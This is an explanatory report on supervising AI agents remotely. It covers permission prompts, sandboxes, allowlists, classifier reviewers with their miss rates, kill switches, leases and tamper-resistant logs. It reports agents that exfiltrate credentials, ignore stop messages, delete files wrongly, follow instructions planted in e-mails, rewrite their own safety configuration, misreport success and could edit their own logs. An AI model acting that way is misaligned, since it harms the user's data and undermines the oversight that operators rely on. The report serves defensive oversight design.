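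People may not notice when their attention lapses. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a preliminary study of 12 people, who could describe such lapses afterwards but might not recognise one as it happened. An operator who remembers answering every prompt can't be sure that she was paying attention each time.

Permission prompts may add to the problem because they always present the agent's choice first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and anchoring, the tendency to agree more readily with a decision seen before forming one's own.

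### The case for a few prompts

Some experiments do show people stopping agents. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested websites with dark patterns, which are designs that steer visitors into choices they don't intend. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent, often because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they also paid less attention to the rest of the page, and eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live browser, which often made them miss actions.

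*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) provides better evidence on individual approvals. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day with 18 actions. One group had to approve actions individually, another had an automatic policy, and the third wrote four rules beforehand. Among the first 94 participants, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved individual actions. The group that wrote rules had only 16 people, so the true difference could be from about 10 to 40 points.

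People in the approval group also approved actions far less often than Claude Code's users did, at an estimated rate of about 40 per cent for a set of seven actions, compared with 97 per cent in Claude Code. The two rates cover different mixtures of actions, so they aren't directly comparable. But a person who decides on 18 requests, several of them involving real overreach, has more reason to read each one than a programmer who expects the hundredth prompt to be as harmless as the previous 99.

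Asking for confirmation during a task can save time. In an experiment with 48 participants, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that intermediate confirmations cut completion time by 13.54 per cent, and 81 per cent of participants preferred them. An early check can prevent the agent from building ten further steps on a mistake. The time saved would probably disappear if the operator took ten minutes to answer each prompt.

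### The case against many prompts

Asking for approval of every action can be less safe than asking about a selection, because each extra request uses up attention that a later one may need. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The reviewer in the second system may be approving by habit when a dangerous action arrives, even though that system looks safer.

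That selection is difficult because people disagree about what is risky. Reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for the same paper agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Under a vendor's default settings, some operators will get too many approval requests and others too few.

Habitual approval also shifts blame to the operator. Suppose the agent sends the bank details to a stranger after the operator tapped "yes" on a prompt that showed only a tool's name. The vendor can point to a record that she authorised it, but she never had the information to prevent the mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write of "an illusion of accountability" in agents that merely describe and summarise their steps for a person to check.

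Approving a plan in advance could avoid some of these prompts. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four forms of supervision with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based forms, but participants were not correspondingly better at correcting those that did occur.

For the invoices, the operator could approve the routine steps before she leaves, in a plan that covers one mailbox and one folder. She would then need to give approval by phone only before the spreadsheet is sent, and the prompt could show the recipient's address, the file and any account number that differs from last month's. She would have a fair chance of noticing an unfamiliar address in that single prompt, but much less chance if it came after eleven requests to open a folder.

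## Which limits and automatic checks work while nobody is watching?

Before she leaves, the operator can decide what the agent can access. An agent without access to her bank messages can't forward them, even if an e-mail deceives it or she approves the wrong prompt on her phone. Security engineers call this least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the access its task requires.

An unattended agent needs limits because its model may carry out a harmful order that looks legitimate. InfoQ (2026) reports an Anthropic exercise in which Claude sent out stolen credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The lesson was that file isolation and restrictions on outgoing connections must stop such a theft even when the request appears authorised.

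### From a separate computer to a backup

The limits below run roughly from those that work however the model behaves to those that leave it more room to do damage.

The strongest limit is a separate computer that holds only the files for the task, because the agent can't read tax records or anything else that isn't stored there. A separate user account on the operator's own computer costs less, and the operating system will block any attempt by the agent to open her personal files. Either measure loses much of its value if she then logs in to her whole mailbox on that computer or account.

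A sandbox lets the agent work on her ordinary computer inside an enforced boundary, such as a set of operating system rules or a virtual machine. It limits only the tools that run inside it, so a sandbox around the command line does not restrict a browser running outside it.

A network allowlist names the addresses the agent may contact. It can stop the agent from sending the invoices to an unknown server, but it doesn't control what the agent sends to a permitted one.

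Narrow credentials limit what the agent can do with an online service. The operator could create a login that can read one mailbox but cannot send mail. The mail service enforces this limit, so it still holds if the agent escapes its sandbox. The limit fails if the agent finds the operator's main password in a file of notes.

A tool allowlist determines which tools the program offers to the model. If the list has no tool for sending mail, the model can request one but can't use it. The command line suits such a list poorly because it can do the work of most other tools, so an operator who allows it allows nearly everything her account can do.

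Time-limited grants end the agent's access after a set period. In the earlier example of the deleted photographs, the agent deleted two files per second for 42 minutes before the operator stopped it, and she lost 5,040. A 30-minute grant would have limited the loss to 3,600, which is still most of the collection. A rate cap of ten deletions an hour would have limited it to seven. Spending caps similarly limit purchases and the cost of running the model. However, a cap of one e-mail a day would not stop the agent from sending the bank details in the first e-mail.

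Drafts and snapshots let the agent act but keep the result reversible. A snapshot is a saved copy of the files at one moment, and it can restore a folder that the agent has emptied, as long as the agent can't delete the snapshot too. A snapshot can't recall a sent e-mail, but the operator can delete a draft before anyone receives it.

### Cowork's virtual machine and what lies outside it

Pluto Security's account from March 2026 describes how Cowork combined several of these limits. Only folders the operator had approved appeared inside the virtual machine. Each session had its own user account, and the session disk was blank each time the machine started. Cowork relied on the boundary around the virtual machine and had little protection inside it, where the main service ran with full administrator rights and the firewall had no rules.

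Code in the virtual machine could reach the network only through a proxy on the host, which checked each address against an allowlist. When Pluto had the agent try to fetch a page from a site that was not on the list, the proxy blocked the request.

The proxy decrypted only the traffic to Anthropic's servers. For other permitted sites, such as GitHub, it checked only the site's name, so it could not distinguish the operator's account from a stranger's. InfoQ also reports that Cowork exposed an important limitation of domain allowlists.

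None of this applied to the browser or to computer use, which worked on the real desktop. The agent's browser tabs were in a separate group, but they shared cookies with the operator's own tabs, so the separation was only visual. The agent could run JavaScript in any page it had open. The virtual machine could therefore keep Claude's code away from her tax folder while the agent had her entire mailbox open in Chrome. The 30-minute limit on computer use in Dispatch tasks did not restrict what the agent could do during that time.

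Anthropic later moved the agent loop from the virtual machine to the host to make Cowork more reliable, according to InfoQ. This probably explains why Pluto's description differs from Anthropic's current one. In local sessions, Anthropic now relies on the desktop app's permission system to keep Claude's file tools within the connected folders. The rule for the operator is the same, but it now depends on the app's code instead of the virtual machine.

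Since October, new tasks on individual plans have run in a cloud environment that can't reach the operator's home network. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* points out that this isolation doesn't limit what Claude can do through access she has granted, such as the connected folders on her computer. The network rules also don't cover web searches, web fetches, connectors or Claude's use of Chrome.

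In October 2026, Cowork let the operator approve actions herself, leave them to an automatic review, or skip all approvals. Under all three settings, it asked before permanently deleting a file. This suits an absent operator, because the file isn't deleted if she misses the prompt. She shouldn't rely on that prompt when Claude works with the mouse, because Anthropic says that computer use bypasses the permission checks on other Cowork tools.

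Computer use still had no sandbox in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude asks before it uses each app, and the operator can put sensitive apps on a blocklist. Investment and cryptocurrency apps are blocked by default. Permission for one app can still have effects in another. If Claude clicks a link in the mail app, the link may open in Chrome even if the operator never allowed Chrome, although Anthropic can prevent Claude from seeing that window. Claude uses the screen only when it has no suitable connector or browser route, so setting up a mail connector makes screen control less likely.

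### Defaults in the other products

Remote Control works in the operator's own environment. In May 2026, its server mode offered a sandbox for files and network access, but Anthropic left it off by default. An operator who turned on Remote Control from within an existing session couldn't use the sandbox option.

Claude Code has a weaker built-in limit. According to Anthropic's *How we approach security*, in June 2026 it needed the operator's permission to write outside the folder where she had started it, but it could read files elsewhere. If she started it in the invoice folder, it could read her tax records but not change them without permission. In Accept Edits mode, it could also delete and move files within the starting folder without asking.

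Codex had stricter defaults. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described a sandbox enforced by the operating system, usually around the current project, with network access turned off. Codex could ask to go beyond that boundary, and by default the request went to the user. A full-access setting removed the boundary.

OpenClaw's September 2026 default, which let commands run on the host without a prompt, was the loosest of these. The operator can turn on approvals, but OpenClaw describes them as guardrails, not isolation. An approval covers the exact request and, as far as possible, the files the command names directly. It can't cover everything a program such as Python may load once it starts. OpenClaw recommends a sandbox or a separate host for anyone who needs a strong boundary.

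These settings can change without the operator noticing. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscriptions. In this mode, a model reviews the agent's actions. In late October, Anthropic began extending it to most of its other apps. An operator who set up her agent in the spring and never chose a default may now have a different form of oversight.

### Why an agent must not change its own limits

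These settings don't limit the agent if it can rewrite them. OpenClaw gives the agent a tool for changing the Gateway's configuration, and until April 2026 a guard protected the sensitive settings with a denylist (a list of forbidden changes). OpenClaw's developers maintained the list by hand and left out some of the sensitive settings they added later, so the agent could change them.

*OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026, GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr) explains that a manipulated model could change how the host ran commands, where it forwarded credentials, and which policies the operator had set. These changes could survive a restart. An email could thus lead an agent to lift a restriction that its operator had set the day before.

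Only the owner's agent could use the tool, but the advisory still has a high severity rating because OpenClaw's security model doesn't treat the AI model as trusted. In version 2026.4.23, OpenClaw replaced the denylist with an allowlist. The agent can now change a few settings for prompts, models and mentions in group chats, and the guard rejects everything else. If a developer forgets to list a new setting, the agent can't change it, whereas the denylist would have left it open.

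The flaw confirms part of the IBM team's earlier concern that an agent could switch off its own defences. Pluto found the same kind of list in Cowork, which blocked specific communication plugins but allowed new ones until Anthropic added them to the list. An operator can avoid much of the problem by keeping limits where the agent's account can't change them, such as in the mail service or under an administrator's account.

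### Tests of an added filter on OpenClaw

Shan and colleagues also used their 47 hostile scenarios to test a filter between the model and the host. The scenarios included disguised commands, instructions hidden in files, attempts to leave the permitted folder, and requests for administrator rights. They ran each scenario on six models for up to three turns of conversation, first without the filter and then with it.

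The filter quickly passes commands known to be safe and checks the rest for suspicious intent and known attack patterns. It also blocks high-risk tools from running outside a sandbox. The researchers used its strict policy, which requires a person's approval for any action of medium risk or above. The filter refuses the action if nobody answers in time.

| Model | Stopped without the filter | Extra scenarios stopped | Stopped with the filter |
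|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 4 | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 2 | 72.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 8 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 2 | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 1 | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 1 | 19.1% |

The choice of model mattered much more than the filter. Claude without the filter stopped a larger share of attempts than any other model did with it. The percentages imply that 156 of the 282 attempts got past the models, and the filter caught only 18 of those, about 12 per cent.

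Attempts to reach files outside the permitted folder were especially hard to stop, with an average defence rate of 17 per cent. Without the filter, the average for all 47 scenarios was about 45 per cent, though Zheng and colleagues mistakenly give it as 17 per cent.

The 17 per cent figure also doesn't show that sandboxes fail, because nothing enforced the folder boundary in the tests without the filter. The researchers logged commands that crossed the boundary but let them run. The model had to recognise unaided that it shouldn't read an ordinary-looking system file, and it usually didn't. Shan and colleagues therefore recommend containers or virtual machines, which block access to the file whether or not the model recognises the problem.

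The paper calls its filter "human-in-the-loop" but leaves tests with real human approvers to future work, so the results don't show how well the filter would protect an operator on a train, who might approve an attack by mistake. The paper also leaves the filter's effect on ordinary, harmless work for later study.

### A second model as the reviewer

Auto mode uses a model instead of a list of patterns to judge the agent's next action. Actions that only read files and edits to files in the project folder go ahead without review. Most other actions, including commands and web fetches, go to a classifier, which in March 2026 ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it examines the action again with more reasoning and makes the final decision.

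The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and the results of its tools, which could include a hostile e-mail. The classifier then checks whether the user authorised the specific action. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them from a shared server.

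Auto mode was designed for programming, which causes a problem for office work. Anthropic lets edits in the project folder through because programmers can review them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. An ordinary folder of invoices has no such history, so the agent could overwrite last month's spreadsheet there without any review.

In August, Anthropic described a class of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside address. The user has to leave auto mode or do these things herself. An operator who wants her agent to e-mail bank details to her accountant should therefore try the task once before she goes away.

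Codex confines the agent to a sandbox and reviews only the actions that would cross its boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, which needed no review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

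OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that can also see what the agent's tools returned, which Anthropic's classifier can't. This gives the reviewer more context but exposes it to whatever those results contain. In May 2026, requests to use a desktop app still went to the user, so an operator who needs computer use in Codex will still get prompts while away.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

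A reviewer can miss a dangerous action or block a harmless one. The table gives the vendors' own figures.

| Reviewer | Test set | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode (March 2026) | 52 real actions that went too far | 17% | |
| Auto mode (March 2026) | 1,000 generated attempts to send data out | 5.7% | |
| Auto mode (March 2026) | 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | | 0.4% |
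| Codex (April 2026) | Generated actions that went too far | 9.7% | |
| Codex (April 2026) | Generated prompt injections | 0.7% | |
| Codex (April 2026) | Real requests that users had approved | | 0.9% |

The two products had different tests, so their results don't show that Codex has the better reviewer. The 17 per cent figure is also imprecise. It represents about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The 0.7 per cent for Codex covers only three serious kinds of attack. Across all kinds, the reviewer missed 9.8 per cent, mostly because it rated those actions as less serious.

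In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. The operator's order to "clear out the old invoices" could cause the same mistake, because the classifier would have to determine whether the order covered the tax records.

An outside test suggests this weakness can be severe. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment that placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. Auto mode failed to block 115 of 142 actions that went beyond the user's permission, or 81 per cent, and wrongly blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones. Some of the misses were of types that auto mode never sends to the classifier, but it also missed 70.3 per cent of the unauthorised actions of the type it does send. The cases were deliberately harder than everyday work, so an operator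 shouldn't expect these rates in normal use.

Anthropic reported more favourable evidence in August. It tested auto mode on dangerous commands that paid testers had reviewed. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier had allowed. The classifier's success rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer, which makes it well suited to long tasks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then attacked it with new synthetic cases. After Anthropic used some of these cases to improve the classifier, the miss rate over the whole collection fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

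Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't asked for. This comparison is weaker because users chose the mode themselves and may have used different modes for different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

Anthropic also commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, which used 72 prompt injection scenarios with ten attempts at each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded without it, so the test shows little about what auto mode contributed. It shows more about Codex's reviewer, which reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent. OpenAI released a newer version shortly before Anthropic published the results.

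### What a miss rate means over many actions

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a few months and one in 1,000 is dangerous. This proportion is invented, but the error rates are those of auto mode in March. The reviewer blocks about eight of the ten dangerous actions and misses about two. It also blocks about 40 harmless ones, so only one block in six is justified. Most of the false alarms do little harm, since the agent usually finds another way to do the same thing.

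The earlier formula for repeated attacks also gives the chance that the reviewer misses at least one of several dangerous actions. With a miss rate of 17 per cent, this is 61 per cent for five actions and 84 per cent for ten. With the 9.7 per cent reported for Codex, it is 40 per cent for five and 64 per cent for ten. These figures again assume that each miss is independent of the others. In practice, misses may cluster within a task, because a reviewer that takes a vague remark as consent will probably do so again.

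The result also depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous. If a better model makes one such attempt where an older one made ten, that helps the operator more than halving the reviewer's miss rate would. An enforced limit works however often the agent tries, so an agent whose login can't delete e-mails won't delete any, even in 10,000 attempts.

Trębacz and colleagues don't claim that their reviewer guarantees security. It checks only requests to leave the sandbox, and in their own tests it sometimes approved commands it should have refused. Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high. Both reviewers work best as a second check on actions where the operator could tolerate a mistake, with firmer limits on everything else. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox to fit the work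 before teaching the reviewer to approve more.

### A permission set for the invoices

For the monthly invoice task, the operator could set these limits before she leaves home.

| Area | Setting | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A separate user account with none of her personal files | Operating system |
| Mail | Read-only access to a mailbox that receives only supplier invoices | Mail service |
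| Files | One working folder, plus a read-only copy of last month's spreadsheet | Operating system |
| Tools | Reading mail and editing spreadsheets; no browser, screen control or command line | Agent's settings |
| Network | The mail service and the agent's vendor only | Firewall |
| Time | Access to the mailbox ends at six o'clock | Mail service |
| Quantity | At most 30 e-mails and a fixed sum for the model's use | Agent's settings and vendor account |
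| Sending | A short script sends one named file to the accountant's address | Her own user account |
| Undo | A snapshot of the folder that the agent's account can't change | Backup program |
| Changes to these rules | Only from an administrator's account | Operating system |

The agent can't send mail under these rules. Instead, the script attaches the finished spreadsheet at six o'clock and sends it to an address that no e-mail can change. The script can also compare each supplier's bank account number with last month's and hold the message if one differs. This check doesn't need a model, so a fraudster can't change its result with a persuasive message.

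Under these limits, the agent could not fetch the bank messages requested in the note, because those messages are in a different mailbox. If the agent misread an order to tidy up, it could damage only the working folder, and she has a snapshot of that.

Several things can still go wrong. The agent could enter a plausible but incorrect amount, and the script would send it. If a fraudster poses as a new supplier, the script has no earlier account number to compare against. A thief with her phone couldn't reach the rest of her files, but could ask the agent to read out the invoices, because its answers go to the phone. The vendor also receives the text of every invoice the agent reads.

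The limits also make the agent less flexible, since it can't collect invoices that a supplier puts on a website. The operator has to assemble them herself from several programs, and one broad permission can undo much of that work. If she enables the command line for convenience, for instance, the list of tools no longer restricts the agent much, although the separate account and the read-only mailbox still do.

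### Official warnings and the vendor's advice

Public bodies had also begun to warn about such agents by 2026. Zheng and colleagues report that CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team, issued an alert about serious security risks in OpenClaw. They also cite joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and authorities in other countries, which they say treats autonomous agent frameworks as critical attack vectors for 2026. These descriptions are brief and second-hand, and their paper misreports the 17 per cent result, so they are better evidence that the warnings exist than of their exact content.

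In October 2026, Anthropic advised users to start with low-risk scheduled tasks, such as summaries, and to review the output after each run. It advised against scheduling tasks that use sensitive files, send messages, make purchases or do anything else that is hard to undo. The invoice task goes against this advice because it handles bank details and ends by sending an e-mail. A cautious operator would have the script save the message as a draft and would send it herself when she gets home.

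## Can an absent operator stop the agent and find out what it did?

An agent can do damage without exceeding any of its limits. Suppose the operator is on a train when she learns that the agent, which was supposed to remove duplicate photographs, is deleting the originals. She can tell the agent to stop, have the program that runs it end the session, withdraw its credentials, or cut the computer's power or network.

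### Ways to stop the agent

A message such as "stop" works only if the model reads and follows it. The program can't pass the message on until the current step ends. If that step is a script that works through a whole folder, the model may not read the message until the script finishes. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting e-mails while she sent it several such messages.

A stop that the program enforces doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. In May 2026, Anthropic listed "/exit", which is a command to Claude Code itself, among the commands that work from a phone in Remote Control. The command still has to reach the host, so both devices need a connection. A green dot in the phone's list of sessions shows that the host is online.

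Stopping Dispatch is less straightforward. If the operator writes "stop" in the thread, the parent agent has to act on it, and the child doing the work may continue in the meantime. Anthropic's Dispatch instructions don't explain how to disconnect quickly. Before her trip, the operator can rehearse by starting a long, harmless task, stopping it from her phone, and checking what is still running on the host.

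To stop an OpenClaw agent, the operator has to stop the Gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Operator incident response*, she does this by quitting the Mac app if it supervises the Gateway, or otherwise by ending the Gateway's process. Either step has to be done on the host, so when she is away she needs SSH access from her phone or someone at home to do it.

A company can also stop an agent by blocking traffic between the host and the model. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) describes a feature for Enterprise customers that sends every prompt and tool result to a server the customer chooses, which allows or blocks it before it reaches Claude. Anthropic presents this as protection against data leaks, but a server that blocks everything could also halt an agent after its current tool call, because the agent needs the model for every new step. Anthropic can also disable some abilities with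 its feature flags, which an operator can't use.

An operator can revoke credentials from a phone if the service has a website for it. If she withdraws the agent's access to her mailbox, the agent can't read or send more mail, but it can still delete photographs. A token the service issued earlier may also stay valid until it expires. If an OpenClaw operator pays for her model through an API key, that key may be the best credential to revoke, because the agent can't choose its next step without the model. This fails if the Gateway has a second model to fall back on.

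Cutting the power stops everything on the host at once, including a running script. A smart plug lets the operator do this from her phone, although a laptop would keep running on its battery. A sudden loss of power can damage files that a program is writing. Cutting only the network separates the agent from the model and stops it from sending anything, but a script that is already deleting files can continue without a connection.

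| Method | From a phone? | How fast | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop message | Yes | When the model next reads the conversation, if it obeys | Running commands, child agents, scheduled tasks |
| Stop by the program | In Remote Control, yes; in OpenClaw, only with a login to the host | Usually seconds, if the host is online | Possibly commands that the agent started, other sessions, scheduled tasks |
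| Revoking credentials | Usually, on the service's website | When the service stops accepting them | Work that doesn't need them, tokens issued earlier |
| Cutting the network | Only with a router she can control remotely | At once | Running commands, cloud sessions |
| Cutting the power | With a smart plug and no battery | At once | Cloud sessions, scheduled tasks in the cloud |

None of these methods can recall a message the agent has already sent, and some don't stop work running in the cloud. Unplugging the computer at home protects the operator's photographs, but a cloud session may still send mail through a connector, and scheduled Cowork tasks still run. Anthropic advises users to pause or delete scheduled tasks they no longer need and to review past runs on the "Scheduled" page, which they can open from any device.

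The first method to try depends on the harm. To protect photographs, the operator should stop the host. If the agent is sending bank details to strangers, revoking its mail access may be quicker and can work even if the host doesn't respond.

### When the connection fails

If the operator loses contact with the agent, whether it stops by itself depends on which device lost the connection.

According to Anthropic's May 2026 documentation, the host process for a Remote Control session exited after roughly ten minutes without a network. The user then had to run the start command again, which an absent operator can't do from the Claude app. During those ten minutes, the agent could not request new steps from the model, but a script it had already started might continue. A script deleting two photographs per second could delete 1,200 before the session ended.

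Codex similarly depends on the host. OpenAI said in May that remote access stopped if the Mac slept, lost its network connection or closed Codex, and resumed when the Mac was available again. This statement covers the operator's access, not whether every command on the Mac stops, so commands may still be running when the host is missing from her phone.

If the operator's phone loses signal, runs out of battery or is left in a taxi, the agent continues until it finishes or needs an answer. The ten-minute limit doesn't apply, because the computer at home is still online.

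Unlike a dead phone, a lost one may be usable by whoever finds it. Signing the phone out from another device ends the finder's access, but a task he has already ordered may keep running, so the operator has to stop it separately. Anthropic's *Release notes* record a partial defence from 25 June 2026, which lets administrators of Team and Enterprise plans require members to verify a device before they view or steer a local Claude Code session remotely. This should make it harder for someone with a stolen password to use his own phone, but it probably does little against a thief with a phone that the operator has already verified.

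### A lease

To stop the agent when the operator is out of reach, the software needs a rule that halts it if she doesn't check in. A lease, which in computing means authority that lapses unless its holder renews it, can provide that rule. A time-limited grant, such as Dispatch's 30-minute permission for computer use, ends on schedule regardless, while the operator can keep extending a lease for as long as she stays in touch.

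Suppose the agent may change files only during a 15-minute lease, which the operator renews by tapping a button on her phone. The timer runs on the host, so the lease expires even if the relay is unreachable. If the agent starts deleting the wrong photographs just after a renewal and she is out of contact, then at two files per second it can delete at most 2 × 15 × 60 = 1,800 before the lease expires, compared with the 5,040 she lost in the earlier example without a lease.

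The lease also interrupts tasks that are going well. A three-hour task needs 180/15 − 1 = 11 renewals. Suppose she misses one in five of them, and each miss costs 30 minutes until she replies and the agent resumes. The expected delay is:

*delay* ≈ *k* × *p* × *q* = 11 × 0.2 × 30 = 66 minutes

Here *k* is the number of renewals, *p* is the chance of missing one, and *q* is the time lost for each one missed. The three-hour task would take a little over four hours. With a one-hour lease she would need only two renewals and lose about 12 minutes, but the agent could delete 7,200 photographs before it had to stop. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the length of the lease should depend on how much damage the agent could do per minute, not on how long the task takes.

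The designer can reduce the disruption from a lapsed lease by removing only the agent's dangerous permissions. The agent could then keep comparing photographs and listing duplicates, but wait to delete them until the operator renews the lease. The program should also let the current file operation finish before it stops the agent, so that it doesn't leave a file half copied.

A lease can't prevent harm done by a single action, such as sending an e-mail to the wrong address. It also fails if the operator renews it out of habit, which is likely after eight or nine renewals. A renewal screen that shows how many files the agent has deleted and whom it has written to since the last renewal would at least give her a reason to look. A thief with the phone can also renew the lease, unless each renewal requires the operator's fingerprint.

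### How does the operator notice a problem?

The operator has to know that something is wrong before she can stop the agent. She might learn this from a completion message, a feed of the agent's progress, or an alert about a particular event.

Anthropic's Dispatch sends the operator a push notification when a task is done or when Claude needs her permission. The completion message comes after any damage, and it reports what the agent believes it has achieved. If the agent misread the order, it will probably report success.

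A progress feed, like the one in Codex or Remote Control, gives the operator a chance to see the mistake as it happens, but only while she is looking. She also needs to know that the feed is current. Pluto Security saw a Dispatch view that was stuck while the desktop session was active. An operator looking at that view couldn't have known whether the agent had finished, had crashed or was still emptying the folder. Showing the time of the last message from the host would help her tell an idle agent from a broken display.

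In Remote Control, the absence of a push notification is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Claude itself decides when to send one, and the operator can't usefully ask it to warn her when it makes a mistake, because it would first have to recognise the mistake. Anthropic warned in May 2026 that Focus modes and notification summaries on an iPhone could also hold notifications back, and that battery-saving settings on Android could delay them.

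Alerts on defined events work best if a program other than the agent sends them. A short script on the host, running under the operator's own account, could count deletions in her photo folder and message her once the agent has deleted 20 files within a minute. At two files per second, the agent reaches that limit in 10 seconds. If she sees the message five minutes later and needs another two minutes to stop the agent, she loses 2 × (10 + 300 + 120) = 860 photographs instead of 5,040. If the script also ends the agent's process, she loses about 20.

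Someone has to choose such thresholds in advance, and a legitimate clean-up will sometimes trigger them. Thresholds also miss subtler problems. Anthropic tells Cowork users to watch for files or websites they didn't mention and for a task that grows beyond what they asked. A program can check addresses against a list, but it can't easily judge whether the agent is still doing the task the operator meant.

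### What a log has to record

When the operator gets home, she wants to know what the agent did and why. A useful log records each order, who sent it and from which device, what the agent read, what it did, and who approved each action. If the log leaves out what the agent read, she may see that it sent a file to a stranger but never find the e-mail containing the instruction to do so.

The table compares the files that Pluto Security found on a Mac with two newer tools for companies. The Compliance API lets an Enterprise customer's reviewers retrieve transcripts from Anthropic's servers. Cowork can also send events to a company's own monitoring system through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting records of a program's activity.

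| Record | Cowork's local files (March 2026) | Compliance API (autumn 2026) | OpenTelemetry export from Cowork (autumn 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | No field that separates senders | The user's account | The user's account and e-mail address |
| Device | The host's system, but not whether an order came from the phone | None | Details of the host |
| Order | Full text | Full text, up to a size limit | Text only if the company turns it on |
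| Content read | Full results of tool calls | Text of tool results, shortened by default | Size and success, not the content |
| Action | Every tool call | Every tool call in the captured transcript | Every tool call; its details only if the company turns them on |
| Approver | The answer to a permission request | No separate field | Whether the user or an existing permission decided |

None of them fully establishes who gave an order. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* says that each session record includes a verified user ID, but this identifies an account, so orders that a thief sends from the operator's phone appear under the operator's name. That matters because Anthropic holds users responsible for what Claude does on their behalf, including messages, purchases and scheduled tasks.

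### Where to keep the log

A log stored on the host is vulnerable to tampering. According to Pluto, any program on the computer could read Cowork's log files. File permissions normally also let programs running under the owner's account change them, so an agent that controlled her desktop, or malware running there, could probably have edited or deleted the record of its own actions. It is safer to send each entry to another machine as soon as the event happens, using an account that can add entries but not change old ones.

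The OpenTelemetry export works roughly this way, as long as the company protects the system that collects the events. Anthropic says the exporter runs on the user's device by default, so an intruder there could block or falsify later events but couldn't change those the company had already received. If the company cuts the host's network to stop an agent, it also stops receiving these events.

For the Compliance API, Anthropic records the conversation on its own servers as requests arrive, so nobody on the host can edit that copy. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, the copy shows what the user asked Claude to do and what Claude returned, not what happened on the device. If the agent started a script, the reviewer would see the command and any output the script returned. To find out which photographs had disappeared, the operator would need to compare the folder with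 a backup.

The transcript also omits material that a reviewer may most want to see. If the program cancels a response before it finishes, for instance because the operator stopped the agent, Anthropic doesn't keep the unfinished part. The reviewer never sees the model's reasoning or images, so a screenshot containing a planted instruction would appear only as a placeholder. The transcript does mark where the program compacted the conversation, so a reviewer can check whether the agent began to ignore a restriction just after a summary replaced the original text.

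### What is the agent's own account worth?

Asking the agent what it did is quick, and the answer may help the operator find the right folder or e-mail. But the answer is poor evidence of what happened. The agent may be mistaken, as Ash was about the e-mail it tried to destroy in the Discord study, or it may be following a planted instruction to leave something out. In Dispatch, the operator also reads one agent's account of another agent's work.

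A program normally sends the earlier conversation back to Claude with each new request. If that history contains a message attributed to Claude that Anthropic can't match to a response it recorded, its Compliance API marks the message as unverified, because something else could have written it.

The operator can check the agent's report against records the agent doesn't control. Her mail service's sent folder shows who received the spreadsheet, and a snapshot shows which files changed. If the agent could delete sent mail, the service's activity log or the recipients would be better sources.

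### The privacy cost

The local files in Pluto Security's study would have helped an investigator greatly. Each Cowork session had a file recording every tool call, with its inputs, outputs, and timing, and the model's reasoning. Sessions with computer use also had screenshots of the whole desktop. Another file linked the sessions on Anthropic's servers to those on the host, so an investigator could trace an order from the relay to what the agent did on the host.

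Much of this remained after the user deleted a session. Cowork removed the screenshots but left the child agents' logs, which totaled 3.5 megabytes in Pluto's tests. These logs contained complete tool-call histories and could include encoded screenshots. The app's main log also kept the user's messages as plain text. An operator who deleted the invoice session could therefore have left her suppliers' bank details in files that any program on the computer could open. These findings describe one version of the app in March 2026, and Anthropic may have fixed the problems since.

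OpenClaw's transcripts pose the same problem. According to an analysis from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, the session logs contain full conversation histories, and the default directory permissions may let other users of the same computer read them. The analysis rates this as a critical threat. OpenClaw's security audit checks for such permissions, and the recommended setting gives only the owner access.

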